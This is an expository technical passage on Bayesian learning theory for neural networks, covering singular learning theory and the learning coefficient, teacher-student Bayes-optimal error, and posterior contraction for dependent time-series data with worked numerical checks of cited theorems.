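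Castillo and Randrianarisoa avoid comparing network structures explicitly by using horseshoe scales in every layer, which shrink the weights of irrelevant connections towards zero. They obtain nearly minimax rates for compositional functions, even when the number of inputs grows with n. Most of their results are for fractional posteriors, but they also obtain results for the ordinary posterior by placing a suitable prior on the noise variance.

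Neural networks can produce deep Gaussian processes too. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) shows that if some layers keep a fixed width while the others grow, the limit is a composition of Gaussian processes, one for each stretch between the narrow layers. The contraction theorem of Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber does not cover these networks as they stand, since it restricts the paths of each process. The narrow layers are essential because, according to *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021), a deep Gaussian process and its posterior both become ordinary Gaussian processes as the deep process's own layers widen.

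## Data generated by another neural network

The rates for smooth functions include the error from approximating the true function f0 with a network. If f0 is itself a network that the model can reproduce exactly, this approximation error is zero, and the remaining error depends only on how much data it takes to learn the weights. Singular learning theory covers this case for a model of fixed size as the number of data points n grows. Statistical physicists study networks that grow along with the data. In some of their models the weights far outnumber the data points, and in others the number of data points per weight stays constant.

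### The free energy and the learning coefficient

In a regular statistical model, different parameters give different distributions, and every small change in the parameters detectably changes the distribution. Neural networks are not regular, because many different weights can compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to develop singular learning theory for such models.

The theory's main quantity is the free energy,

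Fₙ = −log ∫ p(Y₁ | X₁, w) ⋯ p(Yₙ | Xₙ, w) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density of the weights w, and p(Y | X, w) is the density of a response under the network with weights w. The integral is the normalising constant of the posterior. One more data point multiplies it by the density that the posterior predicted for the new response. From this fact, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, derive the identity

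E Gₙ = E Fₙ₊₁ − E Fₙ − S.

S is the entropy of a response given its input. Gₙ, the Bayesian generalisation error, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of a new response to the posterior's prediction. With noise of variance one, Gₙ is about half the squared error of the posterior mean once the posterior has concentrated.

For large n the free energy has the expansion

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

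as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) sets out. Sₙ is the average negative log density of the responses under the truth, λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n, the expected generalisation error is about λ/n.

The learning coefficient λ describes how much prior probability lies near the truth. Let K(w) be the divergence between the truth and the network with weights w, which in regression is ½E(f(X) − f0(X))². For small ε, the prior probability that K(w) < ε is proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). In a regular model with T weights, the region where K(w) < ε is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(T/2), so λ = T/2. Redundant weight settings enlarge the region, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes such models as more compressible than their number of weights suggests. If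 the prior density is positive at some setting that computes f0, λ is at most T/2.

The weight budget gives the same formula for a regular model, because its term T log(1/δ) equals (T/2) log n when the precision is δ = 1/√n. Singular learning theory replaces T/2 with λ, which is smaller when many settings of the weights give the true function.

### A model with two weights

Consider the model Y = abX + noise, with a and b independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and suppose that the true value of ab is zero. The truth corresponds to every setting with a = 0 and every setting with b = 0. The prior probability that |ab| is below ε is

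ε(1 + log(1/ε)),

which is 0.056 at ε = 0.01. If a and b both had to be that small, the probability would be only 0.0001.

K is proportional to (ab)², so the probability that K < ε is of order √ε log(1/ε). That gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two weights has λ = 1. The expected generalisation error is about 1/(2n), the same as for a model with a single weight.

A true value of ab = 0.5 also gives λ = 1/2, because the settings of a and b with this product form curves and only the distance from those curves matters. The multiplicity is then 1, and the prior probability of a product within 0.01 of the truth is 0.0069, an eighth of the probability around zero. The gap between λ and half the number of weights can grow as weights are added. If the slope is a product of ten such weights, λ is still 1/2 instead of 5, and the prior probability that the slope lies within 0.01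 of zero is 0.98.

λ is easy to find when K is a product of powers of the weights. If a weight appears to the power k in K and to the power h in the prior density, its ratio is (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest of these ratios. For a²b² and a uniform prior, both ratios are 1/2. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of variables can bring any analytic K into this form near each point, but finding one is hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes when K is a polynomial in two variables. It also lists larger models for which exact results exist, including some networks with one hidden layer and linear networks of any depth.

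### Deep ReLU networks larger than the truth

Watanabe's expansion assumes that the likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, which rules out ReLU networks because of the kink at zero. Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore bound the free energy directly. They assume that the true function is a ReLU network and that the model has at least as many layers, each at least as wide as the part of the true network it has to carry. If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, then

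E Fₙ ≤ nS + λ* log n + C,

where λ* is half the number of weights in the true network, however large the model is.

The proof uses a large set of weight settings that compute nearly the true function. Some units copy the true network, and their weights must be within 1/√n of their targets. A redundant unit in a later layer receives only non-negative inputs, so it outputs zero whenever its incoming weights and constant are all negative. Its outgoing weights can then take any value. An extra layer can pass on its inputs plus a positive constant, which the output layer subtracts. Only the weights that copy the true network need precision that increases with n, and each adds ½ log n to the bound.

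The width of the first hidden layer matters if the inputs are unbounded. A redundant unit in that layer may be active for some inputs, so its connections to the units that copy the true network must be within 1/√n of zero. Each such connection adds another ½ log n.

The earlier example network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 325 units and 109,851 weights. If the true network has the same number of inputs and layers but only five units per hidden layer, it has 91 weights. A regular model with 109,851 weights would have λ = 54,926. The bound gives λ* = 45.5 for bounded inputs and 845.5 for unbounded ones.

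The corresponding bound on the error, λ*/n, follows only if the error has an asymptotic expansion, which Nagayasu and Watanabe assume rather than prove. Without this assumption, the identity for E Gₙ still implies that the average error over all sample sizes below n is at most (λ* log n + C)/n, but the constant C can be very large. In the example, the proof requires more than 104,000 redundant weights to be negative. Under independent priors that are symmetric around zero, each requirement has probability ½ and adds log 2 to C, which therefore exceeds 72,000.

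At n = 10,000, the bound on the average error is above 7, while predicting zero for a function between −1 and 1 gives an error of at most 0.5. The bound falls below 0.1 only after about 720,000 data points, or more than six per weight, so it is not informative while the network is over-parameterised. The actual free energy may be much lower, because the proof counts only one family of redundant settings.

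*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and dependent on conditions that are often hard to verify, and instead develops bounds for finite sample sizes.

### Estimating λ in trained networks

Nobody knows λ exactly for most nonlinear deep networks, so researchers estimate it around the trained weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the standard method. The method samples weights near the trained ones, with a density that falls off like exp(−nK/log n), and measures the average rise in training loss. If the volume of weights with divergence below K grows like K^λ, the average rise is λ log n/n, so multiplying it by n/log n estimates λ.

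The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps computed on small batches of data. The 2023 paper tested it on deep linear networks, whose true λ is known. One set of tests used 99 networks with around a thousand weights each, 100,000 data points and 10,000 sampling steps. The right step size varied even between networks of similar size, but the researchers tuned it only once per set of tests and warn that some of the estimates may be poor.

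Later work has the same problem. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and that convergence is difficult to check when the true λ is unknown. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimated λ in networks that first memorise their training data and only later generalise, and the sampler was numerically stable only after tuning.

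Even an accurate estimate of λ would not directly give a trained network's test error. The λ/n formula applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood method for singular models. Ordinary training instead produces a single setting of the weights, and the estimate describes only the region around it.

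### Teachers and students

In the statistical-physics approach, a student network learns from data generated by a teacher network with the same architecture. The analyst knows the noise level and the distribution that generated the teacher's weights, and uses that distribution as the prior. The posterior mean then has the smallest expected squared error of any method, called the Bayes-optimal error. This error is an average over teachers drawn from the prior, whereas a minimax rate concerns the worst function in a class.

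The inputs are usually independent standard normal variables. The input dimension d, the width k and the number of data points n all grow together, so the error need not tend to zero as n grows. This doesn't contradict the contraction theorems, most of which keep d fixed. The theory predicts the exact value of the limiting error.

The calculation is possible because, given the data, the teacher and a random draw from the posterior have the same distribution. A single draw therefore has, on average, twice the squared error of the posterior mean. The error depends on only a few numbers, which measure how closely the student resembles the teacher. Physicists compute these numbers with the replica method, which considers several posterior draws at once. The method does not prove its predictions, but mathematicians have since proved many of them.

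### Far fewer data points than weights

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, took n, d and the width of every layer to be proportional to one another. The number of weights then grows like d² and the number of data points only like d, so the network is heavily over-parameterised. They conjectured that the Bayes-optimal error is the same as for a linear function with extra noise:

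Y = √ρ θᵀX/√d + √ε_r × noise,

where θ is a vector of d independent standard normal weights. The value of ρ is the variance of the linear part of the teacher's output. The value of ε_r is the variance of the nonlinear part, which the student cannot learn from so little data, plus that of any noise in the responses.

One of their examples has 500 inputs, one hidden layer of 700 units with activation tanh(2x), and no noise. The network has 350,700 weights. Its output has variance 0.635, of which 0.532 comes from the linear part and 0.103 from the nonlinear part. For the equivalent linear problem, the Bayes-optimal error is 0.29 with 500 data points, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.13 with 2,000. The error approaches 0.103 as the ratio of data points to inputs increases, so the posterior does not contract around the true function.

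Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, achieves the same error if the penalty is chosen well. As in the infinite-width limit, adapting the network's hidden layers brings no benefit.

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, proved the conjecture for networks of any depth with noisy responses, standard normal weights, and smooth odd activations such as tanh. The proof removes one layer at a time and replaces its nonlinear part with normal noise. The result holds when n grows more slowly than d^(3/2), so learning more than a linear approximation requires n to grow at least as fast as d^(3/2).

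### As many data points as weights

The number of weights is about kd, so n has to grow like d² to keep pace with it. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved this case for units that square their input. With weight vectors w₁, …, w_k, the teacher's output without noise is

f0(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ (wⱼᵀx)²/d = xᵀSx/d, where S = (1/k) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ.

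The output depends on the weights only through the matrix S, and certain joint rotations of the weight vectors leave S unchanged. For k ≤ d, the kd weights therefore give S only about kd − k²/2 free parameters. For k ≥ d, S can be any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, so it has about d²/2 free parameters however wide the network is.

Without noise, the error reaches zero once n exceeds the number of free entries. A network of width 2d has 2d² weights but needs only about d²/2 data points, or one for every four weights. An over-parameterised network can therefore recover the true function exactly if its weights are redundant enough.

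The error curve is simplest when the width is a small fraction of d. Let a = n/(kd) be the number of data points per weight, and scale the error so that it is 1 with no data. Without noise, the error is 1 for a ≤ ½, 4a(1 − a) for a between ½ and 1, and 0 for a ≥ 1. The last column of the table gives results with normal noise of variance 0.049 added to the input of every unit before squaring.

| Data points per weight | Error without noise | Error with noise |
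|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.011 |

When there are fewer than half as many data points as weights, the posterior mean is no better than a prediction made without any data. If the data are noisy, the error stays positive as the number of data points, n, tends to infinity at any fixed ratio of data points to weights. Once there are many data points per weight, the error falls like 1/n, as in a regular model.

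Maillard and colleagues derived the formula behind the curve by the replica method and sketched a proof. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) completed the proof in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* for every ratio k/d except 1. Their proof requires some additional noise on the output, however small, though they expect this condition to be unnecessary. The theorem therefore supports the predictions in the noise-free column but does not strictly cover them.

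Maillard and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent on noise-free data. Networks trained from a single random start had about twice the Bayes-optimal error, and averaging the predictions over many starts brought the error close to the optimum. A single posterior draw also has about twice the error of the posterior mean, so gradient descent seems to behave like a sampler here. They leave the proof as an open problem.

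### Learning one unit at a time

With other activations, the output reveals more about individual units. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues analysed such networks with one or more hidden layers and n proportional to d² in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025). For one hidden layer, they found that below a critical ratio of n to d², the student learns only the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, and none of its units resembles a unit of the teacher. Above that ratio, the student's units begin to align with the teacher's. Units with large output weights align first, and in deeper networks, layers nearer the input align before later ones.

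The optimal error can be hard to reach in practice. When the teacher's output weights take only a few distinct values, the samplers and the gradient method they tested stayed in the quadratic approximation. They argue that for many teachers the time needed to escape it grows exponentially with d. Their simulations that reached the optimal error started close to the teacher's weights, which an analyst with real data could not do.

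These results rely on the replica method and on the assumption that the outputs of several posterior draws at a new input are jointly normal. In simulations with 300 inputs, one summary statistic of the outputs differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average, but the general case remains unproved.

How quickly the error falls depends on how unequal the output weights are. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, consider one hidden layer and activations with no quadratic part, such as tanh. A unit with output weight v becomes learnable when

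(n/d) v² / (noise variance + current error)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. Each time another unit crosses the threshold, the error drops abruptly. If the output weights are all of similar size and n is proportional to d², the error doesn't tend to zero as the network grows.

Suppose instead that the jth output weight is proportional to 1/j. The number of learnable units then grows like √(n/d), and the error is of order that number times d/n. This resembles the λ/n formula, except that the number of effective weights grows with the data. The error therefore falls like 1/√n until every unit is learnable, and like 1/n afterwards. With 200 inputs, 100 units and 40,000 data points, about 14 units are learnable, ignoring constants. All 100 become learnable only at around two million data points, or 100 data points per weight.

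The Bayesian student has the teacher's full width and is optimal by definition. But when Nguyen and Barbier trained students on the same 40,000 data points with Adam, a standard gradient method, a narrower student had a lower test error than one of full width. They attribute this to overfitting in the directions that the data do not determine.

Nguyen and Barbier describe their derivation as non-rigorous. Their simulations agree with the predicted errors even at around 100 inputs, but they started the sampler with the learnable units set to the teacher's values, so the simulations do not test the predicted number of learnable units.

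## Time series: stationary and mixing data

The contraction theorems for smooth functions assume that the data points, or at least their noise terms, are independent. In a series of hourly prices or daily case counts, each value depends on earlier ones, which are often the network's inputs. Contraction results also exist for such data, but they require assumptions about how quickly the dependence fades.

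### Where the proofs use independence

*Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, by Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, begins with independent draws from one distribution. Independence makes the likelihood a product with one factor per data point. It also helps to bound the denominator of the posterior probability from below, because the variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. For a function within εₙ of f0, the log-likelihood ratio therefore has a variance of only about n εₙ².

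The tests that separate f0 from distant functions also rely on independence. Their error probabilities fall exponentially in n ε² because each observation adds new evidence, whereas 10,000 copies of one observation provide no more evidence than a single copy. Finally, a small error at the training inputs implies a small test error only if the training inputs are representative of new ones.

The argument for the sieve condition doesn't require independent data, because the likelihood ratio R(f) has expected value one whatever the joint distribution of the data.

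### Stationary and mixing series

A time series is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any k consecutive values is the same wherever the stretch begins, for every k. Mixing describes how quickly the past and the future become independent. Let A be any event that depends only on the values up to time t, and B any event that depends only on the values from time t + h onwards. The α-mixing coefficient is

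α(h) = sup |P(A and B) − P(A) P(B)|,

where the supremum runs over all such events and all t. It is zero if the past and the future are independent at that distance, and it cannot exceed 1/4. The series is α-mixing if α(h) tends to zero as h grows.

Take the autoregression

Yᵢ = 0.9 Yᵢ₋₁ + ξᵢ,

with independent standard normal noise ξᵢ. It is stationary if the starting value is normal with mean zero and variance 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3. The correlation between two values h steps apart is 0.9^h, which is 0.35 at ten steps and 0.005 at fifty. The mixing coefficient lies between 0.9^h/(2π) and 0.9^h/4, so it decays exponentially.

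The dependence still reduces the information in the data, so the mean of 10,000 consecutive values is about as uncertain as the mean of 526 independent values with the same distribution.

If the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.9, the series is a random walk, which is neither stationary nor mixing. Its variance grows by one at every step. For a walk that starts at zero, the correlation between the values at times t and t + h is √(t/(t + h)), which tends to one as t grows. For large t, both values are positive with probability close to 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were independent. The mixing coefficient is therefore 1/4, its maximum, for every h.

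### What independent noise already provides

Suppose that each value is a function of the l values before it, plus noise:

Yᵢ = f0(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ, with Xᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁, …, Yᵢ₋ₗ).

The noise ξᵢ is independent of everything before it, so the density of the series given its first l values is a product of normal densities, one for each Yᵢ − f0(Xᵢ). This is the same likelihood as in ordinary regression, so the posterior has the same formula, and computing it requires no mixing assumption.

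Mixing matters only when one asks where the posterior concentrates. Let Δᵢ = f(Xᵢ) − f0(Xᵢ). The log-likelihood ratio is

log R(f) = Σᵢ ξᵢ Δᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Δᵢ².

The terms ξᵢ Δᵢ are uncorrelated because each ξᵢ is independent of Δᵢ and of all earlier terms, so the first sum has the same variance as with independent data. The second sum depends only on the inputs in the series, and with strong dependence it can vary greatly from one series to another. Mixing limits this variation, so the average of Δᵢ² along the series settles near its average over the stationary distribution.

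Fractional posteriors show how far one can get without mixing. Given the past, ξᵢ is still standard normal, so one can average over the noise one step at a time, starting from the last. The result is

E [R(f)^η exp(η(1 − η) Σᵢ Δᵢ²/2)] = 1.

Functions with a large mean squared difference from f0 along the series thus have an exponentially small fractional likelihood ratio on average. If the prior gives enough probability to functions within εₙ of f0 at all possible inputs, the fractional posterior contracts at the observed inputs, whether or not the series is stationary. Mixing extends this guarantee to new inputs from the same source.

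### A general theorem for dependent data

*Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) removes the independence assumption from the general theory by treating the whole data set as a single observation with a joint density. The prior must give enough probability to parameters for which the log-likelihood ratio of the whole data set has a mean and variance of at most n εₙ². There must also be tests with exponentially small error probabilities, and the covering and sieve conditions must hold. The theorem doesn't restrict the form of the joint distribution, but these conditions must be checked for each type of data.

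They do so for independent observations with different distributions, Markov chains, Gaussian time series and a continuous model of a signal in white noise. A Markov chain is a series in which the next value depends on the past only through the present value. The tests for these chains come from earlier work by Lucien Birgé. A sufficient condition is that the density of the next value always lies between fixed multiples of one function, whatever the present value and the parameter. This limits how strongly the next value can depend on the present one.

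Mixing enters through the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. Apart from a term for the starting value, Ghosal and van der Vaart bound it by

n × (8s/(s − 2)) × Σₕ α(h)^(1−2/s) × (E|ℓ|^s)^(2/s),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio of a single step and s is any number above 2. The bound is still proportional to n, so dependence changes only the constant if the sum over h is finite. For the autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and s = 4, the constant is at most about 156. If α(h) falls only like 1/h, the sum is infinite for every s, and the theorem does not apply.

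The prior mass condition is slightly stronger than for independent data. The prior must give enough probability to functions close to f0 in an L^s norm with s > 2, which penalises large local errors more heavily than the mean square does.

One of Ghosal and van der Vaart's applications is the autoregression Yᵢ = f0(Yᵢ₋₁) + ξᵢ, where f0 and its slope are bounded. The prior is on step functions with independent, uniform heights. The posterior contracts at the rate n^(−1/3) (log n)^(1/2), close to the minimax rate n^(−1/3). At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the two rates are 0.14 and 0.046. They attribute the logarithm to f0 being defined on the whole real line. Strictly, the condition for Birgé's tests holds for normal noise only over a bounded range of values, because the ratio of two normal densities with different means is unbounded in the tails.

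### Sparse recurrent networks

A feedforward network can model a time series by taking a fixed window of past values as its inputs. A recurrent network instead reads the series one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that summarises what it has read. With one hidden layer the state is

zᵢ = ψ(w xᵢ + v zᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the new input, ψ is the activation function, and w and v are weight matrices. The prediction is a weighted sum of the entries of zᵢ. The network uses the same matrix v at every step. With 1,000 hidden units, v alone has a million weights.

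Zhang, Sun and Liang (2023), in *Sparse Deep Learning for Time Series Data*, extend the theory of Sun and colleagues to such networks. As before, H is the number of layers of weights, L the largest width, p the number of inputs, and r and s the numbers of active weights and active inputs in a sparse network that approximates the truth to within ϖ. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The series is strictly stationary and α-mixing, with exponentially decaying coefficients. It follows an autoregression of order l with normal noise of constant variance, and it may also depend on outside variables.
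- The analyst knows an upper bound on l but not l itself. The network reads windows of m values, where m is larger than this bound and much smaller than n.
- The activation of the first layer is bounded, as with sigmoid or tanh. This replaces the usual assumption of bounded inputs, which a series with normal noise cannot satisfy. Later layers may use ReLU.
- The sparse approximating network satisfies r H log n + r log L + s log p ≤ C n^(1−δ) for some small δ > 0, and its weights grow no faster than a power of n.
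- The prior is the mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, with stricter conditions on its parameters than for independent data.

Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of networks farther than a constant times εₙ from the truth is at most of order exp(−n εₙ²). Distance here means the Hellinger distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next value, averaged over the stationary distribution of the past. As with independent data, εₙ² is at most of order ϖ² + [r H log n + r log L + s log p]/n.

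The proof again checks covering, sieve and prior mass conditions, and measures closeness in a norm with a power above 2, as in the theory of Ghosal and van der Vaart. The theorem does not bound the squared prediction error, because the network's output is not clipped.

The formula leaves out the window length m. The effect of a small change in a recurrent weight can grow at every step of the window, so the proof requires much greater precision in the weights than it would for a feedforward network. The negative log of the prior probability grows by roughly 2mH log(rE/H) for each active weight, where E is the bound on the weights. Zhang and colleagues write this as O(H log n), which is correct only if m stays fixed as n grows.

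For H = 2, m = 16, r = 100 and E = 1, each active weight adds about 250, whereas H log n is 18 at n = 10,000. With 100 active weights the total is about 25,000, so εₙ² is at least 2.5. The squared distance cannot exceed 2 on this scale, so the theorem is uninformative at that sample size.

Zhang and colleagues also define their mixing coefficient on pairs of single values, Yⱼ and Yⱼ₊ₖ, rather than on the whole past and future. For a Markov chain the two definitions agree, which is why Ghosal and van der Vaart can use pairs. For other series they can differ completely. Let U and V be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let Yₜ be the fractional part of U + tV. Any two values of this stationary series are independent, so the pair coefficient is zero at every lag, even though two consecutive values determine the entire series.

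Such a series cannot satisfy their other assumptions, because it has no noise. If the true function is bounded and the noise is normal, a window of l values can move close to any other window within l steps, and the usual coefficient decays exponentially. The gap is therefore only in the wording of the assumption when the function is bounded, but it matters for unbounded functions.

### How narrow the narrow Gaussian must be

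The condition on the narrow Gaussian's scale σ₀ shows how demanding the theory is. With T weights and a wide scale σ₁, it requires σ₀ to be at most

1 / [m^H √n T (n^(3/2) σ₁/H)^(2mH)],

and at most a similar expression with nE/H in place of n^(3/2) σ₁/H.

With n = 10,000, a million weights, one hidden layer (so H = 2), windows of 16 values and σ₁ = 1, m^H is 256, √n is 100, and the last factor is 500,000^64, or about 10^365. The narrow scale σ₀ must therefore be below about 10^(−375). The smallest positive double-precision number is about 5 × 10^(−324), so a program using double precision would round σ₀ to zero, which turns the prior into a spike-and-slab prior.

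The scale must be this small because the exponent is 2mH. For a feedforward network with the same numbers, the exponent is only H, and the scale must be below about 4 × 10^(−20). The recurrent condition protects against the worst case, in which a million nearly zero weights distort the hidden state and every later step magnifies the distortion. The condition is sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

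Zhang and colleagues set σ₀ to about 0.0003 in their simulations, more than 370 orders of magnitude larger than this limit. The experiments therefore show how well the method works but do not test the theorem.

### Simulated series with a known order

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use the prior annealing method of Sun, Xiong and Liang to obtain a single sparse network, rather than sampling from the full posterior.

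The main simulated series has order seven. Each value depends on the values one, two, three and seven steps earlier, partly through two S-shaped functions, with noise of variance one. Each of the five data sets had 10,000 training values. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, giving it about a hundred weights per training value.

When the network received the last 15 values at each step, the method deleted every connection between successive hidden states, which turned the recurrent network into a feedforward one. It found all the relevant lags in every data set. About 23% of the lags it selected were irrelevant, or about six across the five data sets. The estimated order averaged 7.4, and the mean squared prediction error was 1.017, very close to the noise variance.

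When the network received only the latest value, it had to carry the older ones in its hidden state. In that case, the method kept an average of 357 connections between hidden states, and the error was 1.056. On a simpler series of order one, the method found the correct order with every window length from 1 to 15, and all errors were between 1.000 and 1.006.

In simulations, a heavily over-parameterised recurrent network can predict almost as well as the noise allows after suitable pruning. The simulated series have normal noise with constant variance, as the theory assumes.

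### Prediction intervals on real data

The method also gives prediction intervals. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the posterior of the network's prediction is approximately normal. One condition is that r²/n tends to zero, whereas r/n tending to zero is enough for independent data. They also adopt a condition on the tolerance for the weights, like that of Sun, Xiong and Liang. Zhang and colleagues' version limits r to order n^(1/12), or about 2 at n = 10,000. The networks in the simulations had many more active weights than that. The interval combines the uncertainty about the prediction with an estimate of the noise variance, and its target coverage is 90% in all the experiments.

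The only real data set with a single long series contains 35,064 hourly French electricity prices from 2016 to 2020. The task was to predict the next day's 24 prices. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate feedforward network with 100 hidden units for each hour of the day, so this experiment did not use a recurrent network. They compared their prediction intervals with those from several versions of conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the size of past errors.

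Zhang and colleagues' intervals contained 90.06% of the prices and had an average length of 20.19 euros per megawatt-hour. The closest competing method, adaptive conformal inference, covered 90.21% with an average length of 22.13. The competing methods used networks that were retrained on a moving window throughout the test year, while Zhang and colleagues trained theirs only once.

The median interval lengths were nearly the same, however, at 20.59 and 20.68. The averages differed because the conformal method sometimes produced very wide intervals. Zhang and colleagues assume constant noise, so their intervals have nearly the same length every day. These intervals can therefore have the right average coverage while covering too little on volatile days and too much on calm ones.

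The other three data sets are collections of separate series. They contain white blood cell counts of hospital patients (MIMIC-III), recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), and daily COVID-19 cases in British local authorities. The networks were long short-term memory networks, which are recurrent networks with extra units that control what the hidden state retains. An interval counted as correct only if it covered all the future values, of which there were 2 for MIMIC-III, 10 for EEG and 50 for COVID-19. The table gives the coverage, followed by the average interval length.

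| Method | MIMIC-III | EEG | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 90.8%, 2.35 | 94.7%, 51.0 | 90.5%, 445 |
| Conformal prediction | 92.0%, 3.01 | 96.5%, 61.9 | 89.7%, 734 |
| Quantile network | 85.3%, 2.64 | 48.0%, 21.4 | 15.0%, 137 |
| Dropout | 1.2%, 0.12 | 3.3%, 7.4 | 0.0%, 61 |

The quantile and dropout intervals were much too narrow on most of the data. The sparse method gave intervals 22%, 18% and 39% shorter than those from conformal prediction, at similar coverage. This advantage depends on the network, and it fell to 6% with a larger network on the EEG data.

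These three experiments do not test the theory for dependent data. If the series are independent of one another, each series counts as one observation and the theory for independent data applies, as Zhang and colleagues note. The values within a series can then depend on one another in any way, and the series need not be stationary.

Independence between the series is doubtful in two of the three cases. All the EEG recordings, 19,200 for training and as many for testing, came from ten people. The 380 local authorities went through the same national epidemic.

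Zhang and colleagues also pruned a language model with 66 million weights. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The dense model had a perplexity of 78.4. With 81% of the weights removed, it was 77.1, and with 95% removed it was 84.5, compared with 87.8 for an established pruning method. The theorem doesn't cover this model, because the next word is one of 10,000 words, not a number with normal noise.

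### Markov chains and the effective sample size

In a later Bayesian result, *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier and Kengne (2024) prove a near-minimax rate and show explicitly how dependence affects it. They assume that the pairs of inputs and responses form a stationary Markov chain, and measure dependence by its pseudo-spectral gap γ, which is 1 for independent data and close to 0 when the influence of the present fades slowly. Let P be the operator that averages a function over the next state, and let P* be its time-reversed version. Then γ is the largest value over k of the spectral gap of (P*)^k P^k divided by k, where the spectral gap is the distance between the eigenvalue 1 and the rest of the spectrum.

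For the autoregression with coefficient 0.9, γ = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With coefficient 0.99, γ is about 0.02, and for a random walk it is zero.

Alquier and Kengne use a spike-and-slab prior on deep networks. The posterior weights each network by exp(−λ × its mean squared error on the data), with λ = nγ/(32K + 10), where K is a constant that depends on the bounds on the responses and the network. This is a fractional posterior with η = γ/(16K + 5) for a normal likelihood with variance one. If responses and outputs lie between −1 and 1, K is about 16, so η is about 1/261 even for independent data. They acknowledge that much larger values of λ seem to work better in some applications.

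A network drawn from this posterior has, with high probability, a squared error of at most order

(nγ)^(−2β/(2β+d)) log³(nγ).

This is the near-minimax rate with n replaced by the effective sample size nγ, so 10,000 points with γ = 0.19 count as 1,900. The error is averaged over the stationary distribution, so the result applies to new inputs. As in Polson and Ročková's theorem, the network can have more weights than data points if d > 2β, but the number of active weights is smaller than n for large n. The architecture depends on β, so this version is not adaptive. The theorem also covers classification and functions built in stages from simple pieces.

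Choosing λ requires a lower bound on γ. Alquier and Kengne point out that γ can be estimated from a single series if the chain has finitely many states, but not in general. Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, use such an estimate in a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound limits the average test error of networks drawn from a posterior to at most their average training error plus a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior.

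For losses between 0 and 1, their penalty is approximately

2λ/(n − 10λ) + (KL + log(1/δ))/(λγ),

where λ is a number below n/10 that the analyst fixes in advance, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Take n = 10,000, a divergence of 100 and δ = 0.05. With the best λ, the penalty is 0.39 for γ = 1 and 1.2 for γ = 0.19. The second value exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is then useless. Underestimating the dependence is worse. An analyst who assumes that γ is at least 0.1 when it is really 0.05 gets a bound that may be false.

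In simulations, the version with an estimated γ was almost as tight as the version with the true value. When the chain has infinitely many states, estimating γ requires strong assumptions about the chain, such as that it is a first-order autoregression. A positive γ is itself a mild condition. A first-order autoregression on the whole real line satisfies it, even though the time the chain takes to settle into its stationary distribution has no upper limit that holds for all starting values.

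Results for networks without a prior are similar. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) bounds the error of fitted networks under a stronger form of mixing. The squared error shrinks with the same power of n as for independent data if the mixing coefficients decay exponentially, and more slowly if they decay polynomially.

### Trends, regime changes and data a learner influences

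A series with a trend is not stationary, because its mean changes over time. If prices rise throughout the training period, the next inputs lie outside the range of the training data, and no contraction theorem bounds the network's error there. Transforming the series sometimes helps. For example, the steps of a random walk, Yᵢ − Yᵢ₋₁, are independent noise, so a model of the steps satisfies the assumptions even though a model of the values does not.

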